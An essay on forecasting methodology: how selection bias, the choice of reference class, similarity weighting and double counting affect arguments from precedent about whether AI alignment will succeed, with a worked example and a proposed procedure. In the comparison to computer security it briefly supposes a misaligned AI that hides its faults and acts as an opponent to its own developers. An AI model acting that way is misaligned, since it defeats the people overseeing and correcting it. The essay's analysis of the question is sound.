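A past case is weaker evidence if someone chose it for its outcome, and a calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose problems like alignment are either hard, in which case 60% of relevant past projects failed, or easy, in which case 30% did. A person picks one of these projects at random and finds that it failed. The likelihood ratio in favor of hard is 0.6/0.3, or 2, so someone who had thought hard and easy equally likely should now give hard a probability of two thirds.

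A pessimist who wants a failure to cite will keep looking until they find one. With 20 projects to search, they will find none only if all 20 succeeded. The chance of that is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, if the problems are easy, and far smaller if they are hard. The pessimist would almost surely have found a failure either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure should hardly change anyone's mind.

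| Projects searched | Chance of finding a failure if hard | Chance if easy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 1.65 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 1.19 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 97.2% | 1.03 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99.92% | 1.001 |

Selection weakens an optimist's success story in the same way. A success picked at random would favour "easy" by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, but one found by searching 20 projects would barely favour it.

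Longer lists of hand-picked failures add less evidence than they seem to. Five failures picked at random would have a combined ratio of 2⁵, or 32. But someone choosing from 20 projects has a 76% chance of finding at least five failures even if the problems are easy, and is almost certain to find them if the problems are hard. The ratio for a hand-picked list of five is therefore only about 1.3.

Reporting all 20 outcomes restores the evidence. If 12 of the 20 failed, the ratio is about 47 in favour of hard. If six failed, it is about 39 in favour of easy, and if nine failed, the record hardly favours either. (These figures treat the projects as independent, which real ones often aren't.)

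People can select cases without meaning to. Green and Armstrong suspect that forecasters who use analogies without a set method find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. Their example is an oil refinery planned for Eastport, Maine. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site, and looked no further. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

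A single hand-picked failure can still refute the claim that such projects never fail, and it can show how a failure happens. Viking 1 shows that a software update can destroy the means of sending further updates, and that is true however Yudkowsky found the example.

### Choosing which cases to count

Anyone reporting a full count first has to decide which cases belong in it. Courts have the same difficulty. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers will want a class with a low background risk, such as women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The other side will point out that she smokes. By adjusting the class, a lawyer can reach any background risk they like. Common sense would lead jurors to reject a class such as women who like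 sushi and drive red cars, but it doesn't help them choose between the plausible classes that lawyers actually propose.

Cheng suggests judging a class by how well it predicts. A very broad class leaves out useful information, while a very narrow one picks up accidents of the few cases in it. Statisticians have the same trouble when they fit a curve to scattered points, since a curve that bends to meet every point usually predicts new points badly. They therefore use formulas that reward a good fit and penalise complexity. One of the best known is the Akaike information criterion,

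AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates someone estimates from the data and L is the probability those rates give to the outcomes that occurred. A lower score is better.

Fourteen of the couple's twenty kitchens ran late. Suppose ten of the twenty were in old houses and ten in new ones. A single class uses one rate, 70%, and scores 26.4. If eight of the old-house kitchens and six of the new-house kitchens ran late, two separate classes fit slightly better but use two rates, which gives them a worse score of 27.5, so the couple should keep the single class. If all ten old-house kitchens and only four of the new-house kitchens ran late, the two classes score 17.5, and the couple should use the rate for houses like theirs.

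This method can determine which of two proposed classes is better, which is all a court needs, though Cheng concedes that no one knows how to find the single best class. In the debate about advanced AI, even comparing two classes is difficult, because the method requires using both to predict the same known outcomes. Hanson's growth eras and taw's failed prophecies have no outcomes in common, so a statistician can't score one against the other.

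Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng with a simpler method. His main example is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian man who smuggled heroin through Kennedy Airport. To sentence him, a court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody proposed using toll collectors as the reference class.

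Franklin counts a feature as relevant if outcomes tend to differ with it, and defines the right class as everyone who shares all the relevant features. Sometimes people can tell from the data which features are relevant. Otherwise they have to rely on what they already believe about causes, and Franklin wants experts or opposing lawyers to question those beliefs.

The method fails when too few cases share all the relevant features, as with Alfred, the only Canadian scout at the rodeo. Franklin writes that the problem of combining figures from the wider classes "unfortunately is unsolved", and that any combination of very different figures is unreliable.

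Alignment has the same problem. Suppose someone thinks the relevant features are that a system can plan against its controllers, that it is more capable than they are, and that a serious failure is permanent. Intelligence agencies have long experience with people who plan against them, and space engineers with faults nobody can repair, but no one has a record of projects with all three features. At most, people can use Franklin's method to argue about which feature matters most, though that is better than arguing about which past event alignment resembles overall.

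### Giving similar cases more weight

Instead of ruling each case in or out, a forecaster can give the most similar ones more weight, as Lovallo and colleagues did with films. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, explain this with Mary, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Her doctor has records of earlier patients, but they differ from her in age, weight and blood pressure. Let sᵢ be the similarity between Mary and patient i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that patient's operation succeeded and 0 if it failed. Mary's chance of success is then

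p = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ)/(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose three earlier patients have similarities to Mary of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the operation failed only on the least similar one. The formula gives a success rate of 1.5/1.6, or 94%, whereas the plain success rate is 67%. The formula gives the ordinary base rate if every patient has the same similarity, and the rate in the narrowest class if only patients identical to Mary count. Most choices of weights lie between these extremes, so the doctor can use all the records without treating all the patients as alike.

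The answer depends on the similarities, which Gilboa and colleagues want to estimate from the records themselves. They define the distance between two patients as

d = √(w₁(difference in age)² + w₂(difference in weight)² + …)

and the similarity as e⁻ᵈ, which shrinks as the distance grows. To choose the w's, a statistician predicts each past patient's outcome from all the others and keeps the values that give the smallest total squared error. If blood pressure made no difference to earlier operations, it will probably get little weight. Mary needs a statistician for this but doesn't need a doctor's opinion about whom she resembles.

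*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason for using this formula instead of another. Suppose two doctors at different hospitals reason in the same way from different records, and both conclude that Mary's operation will probably succeed. It would be odd for them to pool their records and conclude that it will probably fail. Billot and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, if someone's probability estimates from pooled records always lie between their estimates from each set, those estimates must be similarity-weighted averages.

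Their proof doesn't establish which similarities to use. They also warn that the formula may be unreasonable for very small databases, since after a single success it gives a 100% chance of another. They intended it for databases that are large, but not large enough to contain many exact matches. A set of half a dozen precedents for alignment is well below that size.

Gilboa and colleagues point out that the formula also can't extend a trend. Suppose an event happened in 10% of cases that scored 1 on some scale, 20% of those that scored 2, 30% of those that scored 3 and 40% of those that scored 4. Most people would guess 50% for a new case that scored 5, but no weighted average of the old cases can exceed 40%. A superintelligence would be more capable than anything people have tried to control. If control has failed more often as systems became more capable, an average of past cases will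 underestimate the chance of failure, and if control has become easier, the average will overestimate it.

The formula also assumes that past cases have no effect on the new one. This is roughly true of Mary's operation but not of another example from the same paper, an investor who wants to know the chance of war in the Middle East within a year. Governments learn from each war, and some achieve what they wanted, so every war changes the chance of the next. It is also unclear whether a two-year war is one case or two. Gilboa and colleagues know of no method, including their own, that gives an objective probability of such a war. New technologies are more like the wars than the operations, because past cases can affect new ones. AI researchers, for example, have read about Chernobyl and may take more care because of it.

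### Combining several classes

Forecasters often have several reference classes, each with its own base rate. The forecasting guide *combining forecasts* uses the example of whether a book will stay in a weekly top three. The largest class, all books in the previous week's top three, resembles this book the least, while a closer match has only two members. As a rough solution, the guide suggests scoring each class out of ten for how much data it has and how similar it is, then averaging the base rates, weighted by those scores.

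*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 post, recommends something similar for questions with no obvious reference class, followed by an adjustment for what the forecaster knows about the case at hand. Suppose a visitor to San Francisco combines online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, and chooses a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives them a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. They should now expect to enjoy the meal less, because the reviews and the friend's opinion didn't account for the fruit.

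Researchers think well of combining forecasts. Clemen (1989) reviewed the subject, urged forecasters to make combining standard practice, and called for more research into why simple methods of doing so work so well. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method's use in large building projects and describes several hybrids. In one, Bordley started from the record of past projects and updated it with a model of the new project. This produced smaller errors than either the record or the model alone, but Bordley tested it on simulated decisions rather than real projects.

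A commenter under the 2013 post cited a possible reason why mixtures do well. A standard way of averaging models assumes that exactly one is correct and searches for it. In tests by Monteith and colleagues, a version that also included mixtures of models did better. Mixing precedents may suit alignment, which could resemble aviation in some ways and computer security in others without being a case of either.

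The adjustment at the end is harder than the restaurant example suggests. For decades engineers made individual processors faster at a steady rate, and people who extended the trend were right until about 2004, when it broke down. *Model Combination and Adjustment* presents this as a success for causal reasoning, since designers could not cut the energy used per computation as fast as they raised the speed. But a researcher who later checked the industry's own reports found that engineers had warned that leaking current might stop progress between 2003 and 2005, while the reports went on projecting much higher speeds, as targets rather than predictions, until the 2007 edition. The engineers had identified the right cause but did not know whether someone would find a way around it.

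Some forecasters doubt that weights are the answer. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, one reader said the essay didn't solve the problem of choosing between reference classes, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of the following year. Another reader proposed weighting the classes, but pointed out that the list of possible classes has no limit, so nobody can be sure of having considered the right ones. Someone replied that weights are better than nothing, but that forecasters first need a good model of what drives the outcome, after which the choice of class matters much less. That seems right where such a model exists, but when forecasters disagree about the model, they will probably disagree about the weights too.

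The structured analogies method, which beat unaided judgment in forecasting eight conflicts, uses a simpler rule. The administrator predicts that a conflict will end the same way as the analogy the expert rated most similar. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, some of which weighted them by similarity, and accuracy fell from 46% to 39–40%. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only eight conflicts, but the experiment doesn't support pooling analogies.

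The results give some support for following a rule. In the 22 cases where the experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time. The administrator's rule would have been right 45% of the time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The two Comet airliners that broke up in 1954 shared a design and a weakness, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence about how often a new type of aircraft has a hidden fault.

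The likelihood ratios show how much difference this makes. If two randomly chosen projects both failed and had nothing to do with each other, their ratios multiply to 2 × 2 = 4. If one was bound to turn out like the other, the pair has a ratio of only 2. Suppose there is an even chance that one copies the other's outcome, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that both fail is

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48 if the problems are hard, and

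0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195 if they are easy,

which makes the ratio about 2.5.

People can also double count without listing the same event twice. Freitas-Groff's three estimates based on large animals all start from the same extinctions, so if historians found that climate change had killed most of the animals, all three would be lower. The concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' project also started from those extinctions, so their high estimates don't independently confirm his.

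A commenter under *Multitudinous outside views* recommended giving less weight to models that are strongly correlated with others. A simple way to do this is to group precedents with a common cause and give each group the weight of a single case. But every technology comes from human engineers with similar habits, so defining a common cause too broadly would put all the precedents in one group. It is probably best to group cases only when one can name a specific shared cause, such as a design, a company or a decision.

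### An example with five precedents

Suppose someone scores five precedents from 0 to 1 for their similarity to alignment. Engineers had to make the steam engine safe before they understood it well, but a boiler has no goals, so it gets 0.3. Aviation gets 0.4, and Apollo gets 0.5 because it was a huge effort with few chances to practise the real thing. Fusion power gets 0.4 because decades of work have not produced a power plant. Computer security gets the highest score, 0.6, because intelligent opponents keep looking for weaknesses. It counts as unsolved because they still find them.

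| Precedent | Solved? | Weight | Another person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Aviation | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Apollo | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fusion power | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Computer security | No | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weighted success rate | | 55% | 43% |

With the original weights, the success rate is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/2.2, or 55%. Another person might expect a misaligned AI to hide its faults, which aeroplanes don't do. They might therefore lower aviation to 0.2 and raise computer security to 0.9, which makes the rate 1.0/2.3, or 43%. Neither set of weights is unreasonable, so the calculation can't show whether success is more likely than failure.

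The choice of cases matters even more. With the original weights, leaving out computer security raises the rate to 75%, and leaving out Apollo lowers it to 41%. Apollo relied heavily on people and methods from aviation, so the two could be counted as a single case. Giving that case a weight of 0.5 would make the rate 44%.

The definition of success matters most. Boilers burst, aeroplanes crashed, and three astronauts died in a fire during an Apollo test in 1967. If success means solving the problem without a fatal accident on the way, none of the five qualifies and the rate is zero. Hackers still break into computers, but most people bank online without much trouble. If being good enough to rely on counts as success, computer security qualifies and the original rate rises to 82%.

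The 55% is therefore not a forecast of whether developers will align a superintelligence. The five cases are famous projects that came to mind, not a sample from a list. Even with a random sample of five, the standard error would be about 22 percentage points, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 99%. Superintelligence may also fall outside the range of all five cases, and then no average of them would apply.

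The calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two people who reach 43% and 82% can check whether they differ over the similarity scores or over what counts as success. If they define success differently, they need to agree on a definition before more historical research can help resolve their disagreement.

### Listing differences and naming a rival

A score of 0.6 doesn't show why someone chose it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommended that officials list the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before drawing a lesson. Green and Armstrong cite the book for its many examples of American officials who misjudged foreign leaders because they chose or analysed analogies badly. A short list for computer security might look like this.

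| Likenesses to alignment | Differences from alignment |
|---|---|
| Intelligent opponents look for weaknesses | Most attackers are people outside the system, whereas a misaligned AI would be the system |
| Tests can find flaws but can't prove there are none left | Companies can usually repair a flaw after an attack |
| Companies often release products before they are secure | Developers choose how to train an AI, but companies don't train their attackers |

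Such a list makes it harder to overlook an inconvenient difference, and other people can add to it. But counting the rows would repeat Mill's mistake. It is more useful to ask whether each difference makes alignment look harder or easier. Alignment looks harder than computer security because the AI would itself be the opponent, but easier because developers control training. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether developers could still repair an AI after a failure.

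When Barnett complained that people treat analogies as arguments, readers made two practical proposals. One was to pair each analogy with a rival, such as the chimpanzee with the golden retriever, and consider where AI lies between them. The reader who suggested this thought it would be a mistake to give up analogies altogether, because most people need something concrete.

Viking 1, for instance, could be paired with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a badly shaped mirror. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in 1993. Both spacecraft had serious faults, but astronauts could reach only Hubble. Comparing them raises the question of whether developers would still be able to access and change a faulty AI system, which is a much better question than whether AI is like a spacecraft.

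Pairing precedents also has weaknesses. An advocate can choose a weak rival to their preferred precedent, so pairing works better if an opponent chooses the rival. Readers may also infer from a pair that the truth lies somewhere between the two cases, when AI may be more extreme than either.

The other proposal was to treat analogies as weak evidence that ranks below both models and reference classes. On this view, analogies and reference classes lie on a spectrum, and the less people dispute a reference class, the better it is. People playing reference class tennis are really exchanging analogies. They may answer one analogy with another, but should do so briefly and then discuss how each resembles AI. Under this proposal, analogies are still often a good first step towards a model.

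This ranking would discourage people from presenting one vivid case as if it were a base rate. But agreement is an imperfect test of a reference class, because like-minded people can easily agree on a bad one. A model that has already made successful predictions should rank above an analogy, but an untested model may be no better than one. The engineers' projections of processor speed came from detailed models and were still far too high.

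### A procedure

All of these methods involve choices that a forecaster can use to reach the answer they wanted. The best protection is to make those choices before seeing what they imply, which is difficult with famous cases such as Apollo because everyone already knows the outcome. Green and Armstrong disguised most of the conflicts in their study and threw out the answers of experts who recognised one. People comparing technologies could similarly have one person describe each project as it looked at the start, with the names removed, and have others score the descriptions.

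A group that includes both optimists and pessimists could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question, including what counts as success and by what date.
2. List the features that should affect the outcome, and explain why each one matters.
3. Set a rule for finding cases, such as every technology in a particular encyclopedia that could kill more than a thousand people in one accident. Keep every case that fits.
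4. Score each case for similarity without looking at its outcome, and group cases that share a specific cause.
5. Choose the formula, then fill in the outcomes and calculate the rate.
6. Repeat the calculation with equal weights, with each group left out in turn, and with the other side's scores. Report the whole range.
7. Make any adjustment for what is special about AI separately, and state its size, the reason for it and what evidence would reverse it.
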